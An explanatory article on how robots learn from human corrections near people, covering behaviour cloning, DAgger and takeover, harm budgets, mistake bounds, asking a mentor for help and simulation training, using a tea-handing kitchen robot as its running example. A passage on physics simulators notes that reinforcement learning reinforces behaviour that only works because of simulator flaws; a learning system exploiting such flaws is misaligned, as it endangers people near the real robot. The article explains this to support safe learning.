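# Learning from human correction when every mistake happens near someone

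## Why machines need corrections, and why corrections can be dangerous to collect

Some machines learn from people who correct them. A person shows a robot how to do a task and lets it try, then pushes its arm, takes over the controls or marks what it should have done. Training on these corrections changes how the robot behaves the next time. Engineers have taught drones, cars and robot arms this way, largely because showing a robot how to grasp an object is easier than writing a formula that scores its grasp. But people usually correct a machine when it has made a mistake or is about to, so collecting corrections can put people at risk if the machine works near them.

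A kitchen robot might hand cups to a person 200 times a day. Its camera and joint sensors supply readings many times a second, and for each reading the robot must choose a movement, such as closing the gripper, lifting, swinging the arm or letting go. The robot's *policy* is the rule that picks the movement from the readings. A *correction* is any human signal that the movement was wrong or should change, whether the person grabs the controls, nudges the arm, labels a recording or points to a better alternative. An *intervention* is a correction that blocks or replaces the robot's action while the robot is running.

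If the robot sets a cup down too hard and slops tea on the counter, someone wipes it up and the next handover starts afresh. If it tips boiling tea over the person's hand, nothing it does in the other 199 handovers makes up for that. This is an *irreparable error*, which the theory papers call a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. A *near miss* is an error that someone caught or that by luck did no harm, as when the gripper opens early but the person happens to have a hand under the cup.

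Whether an error is clumsy or unacceptable depends on more than the size of the wrong movement. A two-centimetre slip is a nuisance when the machine is holding an empty cup, but it can injure someone when the cup is full. A learner that receives only the signal "wrong" cannot tell these two errors apart.

### Copying a demonstrator

The simplest way to teach the robot is *behaviour cloning*. A person steers the arm through hundreds of handovers while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the readings. The robot never acts on its own during data collection, so this stage is about as safe as having the person do the job.

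Cloning uses a method from tasks like spam filtering, where classifying one email doesn't affect which email arrives next, but a robot's action does affect its next reading. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, ran into this problem when they taught a small drone to fly through a forest. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recorded flight was straight, with trees off to the side. The cloned controller was slightly worse than a pilot and sometimes headed straight for a trunk, closer than any pilot had been. The data didn't include the hard turn it needed there. The same problem arises in the kitchen when the cup slips a centimetre in the gripper and the handle tilts. No demonstration contains a tilted handle, so the robot's next movement is close to arbitrary and takes it even further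 from the situations it was trained on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic worst case for this drift. If the cloned policy has a chance e of picking a wrong action in a situation the demonstrator would have met, then over a task of T steps it may make up to about e·T² more mistakes than the demonstrator. This is because each of the T steps carries a chance e of a first slip, and one slip can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

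Suppose a handover takes 100 steps and e is 0.01. Then e·T² is 100, so the upper limit on expected mistakes is one at every step. The actual number can be lower. If the policy errs 1% of the time until its first slip and at every step from then on, it makes about 37 wrong steps per handover on average, compared with one if errors did not compound. About 127 of the day's 200 handovers would contain at least one slip.

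### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a track that floats in space, and found that extra laps by the human driver brought no improvement. The laps were all alike, and hardly any showed how to get back from the edge. Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects human labels on the situations that the learner itself reaches:

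1. A person demonstrates the task, and training produces a first policy by cloning.
2. That policy controls the robot, and a recorder stores the situations it gets into.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Training fits a new policy to all the data so far, old and new, and the loop goes back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the data includes tilted handles and what a person does about them. The worst case falls to roughly u·e·T extra mistakes, where u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 1, this is the e·T bound that people usually quote for DAgger. With the same numbers as before, it allows one mistake per handover, compared with 100 for cloning.

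The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Cloning's e comes from situations the demonstrator encounters, while DAgger's comes from situations the learner encounters, where the right action may be harder to predict, so DAgger's e may be larger. The factor u matters more than this difference. DAgger's advantage is greatest when u is small, which happens only when the expert can get back to normal within a few steps of the learner's mistake, as with tea spilt on the counter. If one wrong action can spoil the whole handover, u is 100 and DAgger's bound is as bad as cloning's. A scald can't be undone, and the bound understates its harm because the largest loss it can count is the remainder of the task.

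Step 2 is dangerous because the learner has to reach the bad states its own mistakes lead to. In the kart game this was harmless. When the kart fell, the software put it back in the middle of the track, and after 15 rounds of one lap each it no longer fell. The forest drone had no such reset. It flew on its own commands while the pilot moved a joystick connected only to the recorder. When the drone turned towards a tree, the pilot could record the right command, but doing so did not change the drone's course.

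Ross and colleagues let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and kept the drone on a light tether. Those precautions changed the data, because a flight that the pilot cuts short never reaches the states just before a crash. DAgger's guarantee then holds only if some learnable policy can stay inside the region the pilot considers safe. After three rounds in a thinly wooded park, with nobody in its way, the 420-gram drone averaged about 50 metres between failures.

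The quality of the labels was a second problem. Pilots who could not feel the effect of their steering tended to oversteer, so the researchers drew the commanded direction on the screen and replayed the video at a third of its speed for labelling. DAgger also has an optional setting in which the expert's action takes effect some fraction of the time, and more often in early rounds, when the policy is at its worst. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this random switching feels to the person like a lag in the controls, and that it can make the combined system unstable even when the human and the policy are each stable alone. In their version, a person watches, takes full control when things look unsafe, and keeps it until the robot is back somewhere safe. They tested it on a real car with a safety driver aboard and simulated obstacles. They warn that the method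 does not suit settings where the person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

Human takeover is still common in 2026. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to folding clothes, where small errors in grasping and alignment accumulate. *RoboPrompt* (2026), a system for steering robots with sparse human input, went through DAgger rounds on three real tasks, including hanging up a cup. Each round raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next. But the operator usually takes over when an error becomes visible or looks likely, according to *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026). That can leave very little time to act when the robot is holding a full cup above someone's wrist.

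### Does the learner have to be there?

For about a decade, the gap between e·T² and e·T was the standard argument for collecting corrections live. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from how people had trained and analysed cloning. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the action the person took, and they measured error as the chance that a run contains any disagreement. The learner's run and the demonstrator's run are identical until the first disagreement, so that chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and demonstrations alone are enough to estimate it. If it is 0.01 for a whole 100-step handover, rather than for each step, the expected loss is at most 0.01 × 100, or one step.

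With enough demonstrations cloning reaches that level, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to T. Three conditions apply:

- The kind of policy in use must be able to represent the demonstrator exactly.
- The demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation.
- One set of parameters must serve every step of the task, as it does in nearly all practical work.

Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in every case. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the quadratic growth can return, even with live queries. Interaction can still help in particular cases, such as when the demonstrator's first move is hard to copy but the repair after a wrong first move is easy to learn.

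This may not fully carry over to a robot arm, because joint angles and speeds are continuous. A learned policy never matches them exactly, so on a strict count the learner disagrees with the person at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, a learner can't reach the accuracy Foster and colleagues rely on. They construct systems where disturbances die away by themselves, but where any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone still accumulates error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no significant growth with task length on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions.

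Even when errors grow exponentially, some remedies don't require letting the learner act in the world. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices among robot engineers prevent this growth. One is to have the policy carry out a short sequence of actions before using new sensor readings, which works when the system settles by itself after a disturbance. An arm with a good low-level position controller settles this way, but spilled tea doesn't. The other practice is to add random jolts while the person demonstrates, so that the recording includes recoveries.

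In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already tried such jolts, sized to match the errors they expected from the trained robot. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbed demonstrator lost 5% of its reward during training, while the policies DAgger ran scored 80% below the demonstrator. Four people then used the method to teach a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, and it performed 62% better on average than after plain cloning. In the kitchen, this means shaking a cup on purpose while a person steers. This can be done with cold water and nobody in the other chair.

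Live labels still have one clear advantage, which is in labelling effort. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labelled situations, whereas Foster and colleagues count whole runs. By Li and Zhang's measure, interactive labelling provably beats cloning, provided that a live label doesn't take much more effort than a recorded one and that the expert can easily recover from the learner's mistakes. The second requirement is the condition on u again. So the length of a task alone is no longer a good reason to put a half-trained robot in front of a person. The better reason is that the robot will get into situations that no demonstrator produces, even with jolts. Live correction is a sound way to learn about those situations as long as the mistakes on the way there are recoverable.

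### Trial and error, and the Heaven or Hell problem

*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrator. A designer defines a reward, for instance one point for a cup that arrives full and a deduction for a spill. The machine tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. The machine has to try a new action to find out whether it is better than the usual one. Plaut and colleagues observe that most learning methods with formal guarantees in effect try every possible behaviour, relying on the assumption that good performance later can offset any error. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that each attempt on a real robot also takes time, equipment and often human supervision. A failure may damage an object or leave the robot where its plan cannot continue.

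Without that assumption, a learner faces a simple obstacle that Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way back. Suppose the kitchen gets a new kind of lidded cup that the robot can grip in two ways. One grip is secure. The other pops the lid and scalds the person, and people never let the robot handle a cup again.

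A cleverer rule for choosing the grip does not help. Suppose there is a second kitchen in which the two grips have swapped roles. Before the first attempt the robot has the same data in both kitchens, so any rule picks the first grip with the same probability in both, and in at least one kitchen it picks the ruinous grip with probability at least one half. If each good handover is worth one point, the expected *regret*, meaning the shortfall against someone who knew the right grip, is at least 100 points on the first day in that kitchen and grows by another 100 every day. Refusing to touch the new cup does not solve the problem, because the robot then loses the benefit of the secure grip.

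Some theoretical work avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that someone periodically resets the learner to the start, which is reasonable for a video game. Other work measures only whether the learner does as well as possible from its current state. By that standard, a robot that has scalded someone and can never work again is performing optimally, because all its remaining actions are equally worthless.

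Information from outside the robot's own trials can break the tie, and it can come from four sources. A person can show the robot the right grip, and Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with such a mentor can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. A simulator can let the lid pop with no real hand underneath, if it models lids correctly. The robot can also start with the assumption that an untried grip is bad until there is evidence for it, but then it may never discover the good one. Finally, a known limit, such as a maximum force for squeezing a lid, can rule out the scald before the first attempt, but someone must already have worked out the right force.

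## Setting a limit on the number of mistakes

Demonstrations, simulators, cautious assumptions and fixed limits prevent many mistakes, but a robot that is still learning will make others. Before it works near people, its builders can estimate how much harm to expect by multiplying four numbers. The result is a *harm budget*:

expected injuries = actions × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × chance that an uncaught error injures someone

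Suppose the kitchen robot performs 10,000 handovers, which takes 50 days at 200 a day, and gets 2% of them wrong, for a total of 200 errors. If a person catches 95% of the errors, 10 get through. If one in 100 of those injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.1. For a single kitchen, that is one injury every 500 days on average, but a company with 1,000 robots at this stage of training should expect about 100 injuries in 50 days.

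Safety engineers break risk down in a similar way. According to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), the international standard ISO 12100 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, how often something hazardous happens, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. The kitchen formula leaves out severity, so a scratch and a bad scald each count as one injury. Builders can account for severity by setting a separate limit for each grade of injury.

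### When the factors move together

The formula is exact only if the builders measure each factor on the cases left over from the earlier factors. In particular, the last factor has to be the injury rate among errors that got past the person. Because few errors get past the person, builders might use the injury rate among all errors instead, for instance from tests with a dummy hand, but the formula is then only approximate.

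This shortcut can badly underestimate the harm. Suppose 180 of the 200 errors are slow and harmless, and the person catches every one. The other 20 are fast. One in ten of these would injure someone if uncaught, and the person catches only half of them. Overall, the person still catches 95% of errors, and one error in 100 would still injure someone if uncaught. But all 10 uncaught errors are fast, so the expected number of injuries is 10 × 0.1 = 1, ten times the original estimate.

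Fast errors are hard to catch because people need time to react. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides a person's response into perceiving, deciding and moving, and puts perception alone at 50 to 200 milliseconds in typical cases. In 200 milliseconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 5 centimetres, and one moving at one metre per second travels 20, before the person has begun to decide what to do. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore recommends slow movement during programming and troubleshooting, so that a technician has time to press the emergency stop before the arm arrives. Strange errors cause a similar problem. A person who has never seen the robot swing a cup backwards will not have padded the shelf behind it, and may take longer to recognise the swing as a mistake.

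Engineers face the same difficulty when they multiply the failure rates of successive layers of protection in an industrial plant. HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that this calculation requires every layer to be independent of the others and of the control system. Independence is hard to demonstrate for a human operator, who may both run the process and serve as one of its safeguards. In the kitchen, the person who is supposed to catch the error is often also the person reaching for the cup.

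Lowering the error rate also has a drawback, because it gives the robot fewer corrections to learn from. Over the 10,000 handovers, the robot would make 200 errors at a 2% error rate but only 20 at 0.2%. If one error in 100 involves a loose lid, the 200 errors will probably include one of that kind, but the 20 probably won't. So a robot can have a low error rate and still have learned very little about its rarest and worst mistakes.

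### How few mistakes are enough

Learning theory can give the exact number of mistakes a learner needs, at least in simple settings. Suppose the robot has to predict whether it can swing a jug at full speed without spilling. The jug holds a whole number of millilitres from 1 to 1,023. The robot knows that full speed is safe up to some limit, which could be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, so it has 1,024 candidate rules. After each prediction it receives the right answer, and the jugs may arrive in the least helpful order possible.

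The robot could follow any rule that fits the answers so far. Each mistake might eliminate only the rule it was following, so with 1,024 rules it could make up to 1,023 mistakes before only the right one is left. The *halving algorithm* instead predicts whatever most of the surviving rules predict, so each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 rules to one, so the robot makes at most 10 mistakes however many jugs arrive. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) shows that for any finite set of rules, the algorithm's limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules.

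Ten mistakes may still be too many, because the limit counts all mistakes equally. Slowing down for a jug that was safe wastes a few seconds, but swinging one that is too full can spill boiling water on someone. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of full speed, all ten mistakes can be spills.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a stricter standard, called *KWIK* after the initials of the title. A KWIK learner must not make a wrong prediction, but it may say "I don't know" and is then told the right answer. In the jug problem, it predicts only when all the surviving rules agree. When they disagree, the right answer eliminates at least one rule, so the learner can say "I don't know" at most 1,023 times.

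It reaches that number if the true limit is 1,023 and the jugs arrive in order of fullness, starting with 1 millilitre. Only the rule with a limit of 0 classifies the first jug as unsafe, so when the robot hears that the jug was safe, it can eliminate only that rule. The next jug likewise eliminates only the rule with a limit of 1. The halving algorithm would make no mistakes on this sequence.

A cautious learner has to say "I don't know" much more often when outcomes vary at random. If a grip sometimes slips by chance, the learner can tell little from one trial about how often it slips. A KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" about 18,400 times, according to Li and colleagues' formula, to estimate that one probability to within a percentage point with 95% confidence.

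Allowing a mistake can save many questions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum let the learner predict when only a small minority of the surviving rules disagree, and ask otherwise. With 1,024 rules, a minority is small if it contains fewer than 32. Each question eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner asks at most 32 questions before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the learner can avoid another by asking whenever they disagree. The total is at most about 64 questions, and adjusting the threshold lowers this limit to about 45. The general formula gives about 30 questions with two permitted mistakes and 20 with four.

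Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mistake. Suppose exactly one of a café's 1,024 cups has a cracked base that gives way in the gripper. A robot that treats every cup as sound makes only one mistake, and learns which cup was cracked when it breaks and spills hot tea over someone's hand. To avoid that mistake, the robot would have to ask about each new cup, up to 1,023 times.

The *Littlestone dimension* extends these counts to any set of rules, including infinite ones. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can always force by picking each situation, waiting for the prediction and then declaring it wrong. The opponent must keep at least one candidate rule consistent with all the answers so far. Some algorithm never makes more mistakes than this number, although it may be very hard to run. The dimension is 10 for the jug and 1 for the cracked cup. Filmus, Hanneke and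 colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, proved a matching result for learners that choose partly at random. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, extended the measure to learners that may decline to answer, so it also covers the trade-off between mistakes and questions.

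The dimension can be infinite even for a simple rule. If the robot measures the jug's contents as a real number instead of in whole millilitres, the opponent can always pick the midpoint of the range where the limit might lie. The range halves each time but never runs out, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever.

### Why a falling error rate is not enough

Even if a robot avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 37% (0.9999 raised to the power of 10,000).

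In most learning theory, the measure of a learner is its average performance. *Sublinear regret* means that the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero. If the number of mistakes grows as the square root of T, for example, a learner that makes about 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps will have made about 1,000 after a million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but it has made ten times as many mistakes. That is good progress if a mistake only splashes the counter, but unacceptable if each one scalds someone.

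*Subconstant regret* is a much stronger requirement, under which the total shortfall must tend to zero as T grows. The total harm cannot shrink during a run, but T is the planned length of the run, and the learner's settings can depend on it. A learner that will run for a million steps uses stricter settings from the first step than one that will run for 10,000. With the right settings, its total risk over the million steps is lower than the other learner's over 10,000.

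### Asking a mentor before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives conditions under which a learner can meet this standard. At each step, the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff at each step, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

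The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. When the learner sends a query, the mentor shows it the policy's action, and the learner takes it. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the learner's. If the mentor's chance is 0.99 and the learner's is 0.97, the regret is 0.02.

The learner never observes the payoffs. After an uneventful handover, nobody can tell whether the risk had been one in a million or one in ten. All the learner has to go on is what the mentor did when asked, so it needs some way to apply that advice elsewhere. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols:

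|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, m gives the mentor's action, μ gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a fixed number. If L is 0.001 per millilitre and the robot picks up a cup holding 205 millilitres with the grip the mentor chose for one holding 200, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most 0.005.

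#### Why this is impossible in general

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if a learner's number of queries is sublinear in T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe while the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the learner knows L and the full list of situations in advance.

The proof describes each situation by a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section but slightly risky towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about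 any other section.

Suppose a run has a million steps and 10,000 queries, and L is 1. The proof uses 100,000 sections, the square root of the product of steps and queries. At least 90% of the sections never contain a query. The learner can only guess in those, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 2.5 in a million, but together they reduce the learner's chance of getting through the run to about one in three. If the run lasts 100 million steps and the learner still asks 10,000 times, its chance falls to a few in a million.

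The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. The learner can ask about every section if there are too few, but if there are too many, each is so narrow that local generalization makes the wrong action almost harmless.

#### The algorithm

This construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with an unrelated answer in every section. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension.

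A finite *VC dimension* is also enough if situations come with some randomness and don't cluster too tightly in any one region. This condition stops an opponent from repeatedly choosing the exact midpoint. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is only 1 for the jug with a real-valued limit, since a fuller jug can't be safe when an emptier one isn't.

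The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random, favouring those with more weight.
2. With a fixed small probability it queries the mentor anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge.
3. Otherwise, it finds the action that the chosen policy recommends and looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the same action.
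4. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the input is unfamiliar. The learner asks the mentor and records the answer. If it is similar enough, the learner takes the recommended action.

Steps 1 and 2 limit how many wrong actions the learner takes. Steps 3 and 4 limit how dangerous each wrong action can be, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. As in the harm budget, the total risk is the number of mistakes times the harm per mistake, but here the algorithm controls both factors and makes the harm per mistake shrink faster than the number of mistakes grows.

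#### What the guarantee costs

Let n be the number of measurements that describe a situation, such as the fill level and the tilt of the handle. The regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). As required, the regret goes to zero as T grows, and the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only how the bounds scale. For a million steps and one measurement, the algorithm makes around 100 mistakes and queries the mentor on about 10% of steps. Each mistake adds at most about one in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so the regret is about 0.01.

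With ten measurements, the learner queries the mentor on about 72% of steps, and the regret is still about 0.52, which is too high to be much of a guarantee. Getting the regret down to 0.01 would take about 10^42 steps, because the learner needs recorded advice close to almost any situation it might meet. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line at intervals of a tenth, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes ten billion.

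Most of these queries are the random ones in step 2, which occur at a constant rate throughout a run. The learner becomes more self-sufficient only in the sense that a run planned to be longer has a lower query rate from the start.

### When actions change what comes next

In this model, the mentor and the learner face the same sequence of situations, so a wrong action can cause a catastrophe but cannot otherwise leave the learner in a worse place than the mentor. The model also ignores usefulness, so it doesn't penalize a robot that avoids scalding anyone by never handing over a cup. Plaut and colleagues' paper on irreversible dynamics, which discusses the "Heaven or Hell" problem, removes both restrictions. The learner has to earn reward in a world where its actions affect what happens next, possibly forever, and nobody resets it. Its run is now compared with a separate run by the mentor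 from the same start. If the mentor chooses the secure grip and the learner pops the lid, the learner's regret includes all the handovers it can no longer do.

The proof starts from an ordinary learning algorithm for a setting where no mistake is catastrophic, and turns it into one for the harder problem in three *reductions*:

- **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** An ordinary algorithm, such as halving, receives the right answer after every step. The new algorithm asks for it only on randomly chosen steps and learns only from those. If it asks on a tenth of the steps, the limit on expected mistakes becomes ten times as high. For the jug, 1,000 queries over 10,000 steps would raise the limit from 10 mistakes to 100.
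- **From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe.** The learner follows that algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones, as before. The expected total of irreversible damage, compared with the mentor, is at most L times the familiarity threshold times the number of mistakes.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This step requires no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on irreversible damage, if each step earns at most one point.

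The last reduction is surprising, since avoiding scalds in one kitchen doesn't make a robot useful there. It works because the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The learner never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whichever definition applies. We can therefore define catastrophe as entering any chosen set of bad situations, and the guarantee then implies that the learner rarely ends up in worse situations than the mentor. Its actions in any given situation are also nearly as good as the mentor's. The factor of roughly T appears because one irreversible mistake can forfeit the reward from every later step.

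The same proof gives a different balance between safety and queries. For a million steps and one measurement, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the query rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but the regret for catastrophe rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. With ten measurements, the query rate is about 53% and the regret stays above one half. The reward guarantee is only sublinear, so the learner may fall about 3% short of the mentor's reward with one measurement and about 53% short with ten.

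Earlier guarantees for learners with a mentor in such environments assumed a finite number of situations, so that the learner could eventually ask about each one. A robot with a camera will never see the same image twice, so Plaut and colleagues needed a measure of similarity between situations.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The mentor has to be safe, because regret only compares the learner with the mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per step, a learner with zero regret still has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but has the option of doing nothing. The mentor also has to be consistent, and people often aren't. The drone pilots who oversteered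 when they could not feel the effect of their commands could fly well, but they would have been unreliable mentors.

The class of candidate policies has to include the mentor's. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied what happens when the true rule differs from the best candidate in a few situations. For some sets of candidates, a learner that declines to answer only a finite number of times must make at least as many mistakes as there are exceptions. If the lidded cups in one cupboard break the rule that fits all the others, questions about ordinary cups won't reveal the exception.

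A very broad class is more likely to include the mentor's policy, but it raises both the regret and the number of queries, and it makes the algorithm impractical to run. The 2024 version replaces an infinite class with a finite list of policies that approximate it. For one measurement, a million steps and a VC dimension of 10, the general limit on the length of that list is about 10^56 policies, each with its own weight. Plaut and colleagues say that their later algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because such lists take so much computation.

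The similarity assumption is the hardest to check. The learner needs an accurate distance to the nearest relevant example, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of what makes two situations alike. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly class them as similar.

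The learner must also observe everything that matters. Two cups can look identical to a camera even if one holds lukewarm water and the other holds water that has just boiled. A mentor who had filled them would handle them differently, but the robot would apply advice about the lukewarm cup to the hot one.

Finally, help has to arrive before the learner acts. In the model, the situation stays as it is while the mentor answers. A robot can do this only if it can wait safely. It can pause before picking up a cup, but pausing halfway through a pour may itself cause a spill. The demand on the mentor also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole handover, a million steps take nearly 14 years at 200 a day, and a 10% query rate means 20 questions a day. If the robot chooses a movement ten times a second, a million steps take about 28 hours of operation, and the same rate means one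 question every second, which may be as much work for the person as steering the arm.

The model omits two kinds of evidence that a real robot could use. The first is near misses. Plaut and colleagues point out that someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, but their learner does not learn from bad experiences in this way. The second is data collected before the robot starts work. Their learner begins with none, but they expect that an initial dataset would remove the need to cover every region of the space with live queries and could improve the bounds considerably.

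## Learning in simulation before anyone is in range

A robot can make many of its early mistakes in a simulator, where a spilled drink scalds nobody. This avoids the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because the software resets the scene after each mistake. Simulation is also fast. If a handover takes ten seconds, a thousand simulated kitchens running at normal speed produce 360,000 handovers an hour. The real robot, doing 200 a day, would need nearly five years to match that.

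Engineers can build the simulator by writing the kitchen's physics by hand, or by training a model on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would show next. Either way, the policy adapts to the simulator, so an error in the simulator can lead the robot to make a mistake near a person.

### Simulators built from physics

A physics simulator stores the position, speed, mass and friction of every object in the scene. At each small time step it calculates the forces, moves the objects and draws the camera's view. The policy uses that view to choose a movement, and reinforcement learning rewards it for cups that arrive full. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits this method with robots that walk over difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing. Both tasks mostly require the machine to control its own body.

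Tea is harder to simulate. Most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with simple friction, but real fingertips deform, and a real cup can stick, slip and stick again. Simple models cannot fully capture how liquids flow. Real motors respond late, and they deliver less force when the battery is low. Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse because it reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. If the simulated cup has too much friction, the best grasp in simulation may be a quick, light pinch that would drop a real cup. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger anyone nearby.

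Even safety measures can widen the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls that stop the arm at a boundary, but leave them out of the simulator. The first time the real arm stops at a wall while holding a tilted cup, the policy is in a situation that its training didn't cover.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which every simulated run uses slightly different physics. One run might have a 150-gram cup and a 10-millisecond delay between command and movement, and the next a 500-gram cup and a 60-millisecond delay. The light pinch fails in some of these runs, so training favours a grip that holds in nearly all of them. If the ranges are wide enough to include the conditions in the real kitchen, that grip will probably hold there too.

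This only covers the quantities that someone decided to vary. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that a fixed list of parameters cannot represent some effects that change with the robot's state, such as a motor's uneven response or the give in a surface. They instead use neural networks to disturb the simulated joints directly, based on the robot's current state. Their humanoids coped better with unfamiliar conditions in simulation and on hardware. But disturbing the joints cannot teach the kitchen robot that a lid can pop off if the simulation models the lid and cup as one piece.

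Another way to reduce simulation error is to simulate less. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state, since a walking robot may fall if it freezes. Each simulation starts from a state recorded on the real robot and covers only the stopping manoeuvre, so the motion leading up to it adds no simulation error.

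Engineers can also train one policy on both simulated runs and human demonstrations. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) found that such policies switch between simulated and demonstrated behaviour within a single run. In situations that only the simulator covered, they use the simulated behaviour, even if a person would act very differently. Someone used to a robot that moves like its demonstrator could therefore be surprised just when something unusual happens.

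### Simulators learned from recordings

A *learned simulator*, also called a world model, learns from recordings instead of using equations for cups or friction. It predicts the next camera images from the recent images and the robot's planned movements. The software then feeds the predicted images back in and repeats the process, which produces a video of a run that never took place, called an *imagined* run by researchers.

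Such a simulator can reproduce cloth, liquids or a lid that pops off without anyone describing them, if the recordings show them. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of simulators that generate video, identifies this dependence on training data as a core problem in rare or safety-critical situations. For example, a kitchen with good safety practices will have few recordings of scalds.

### Rating accidents that never happened

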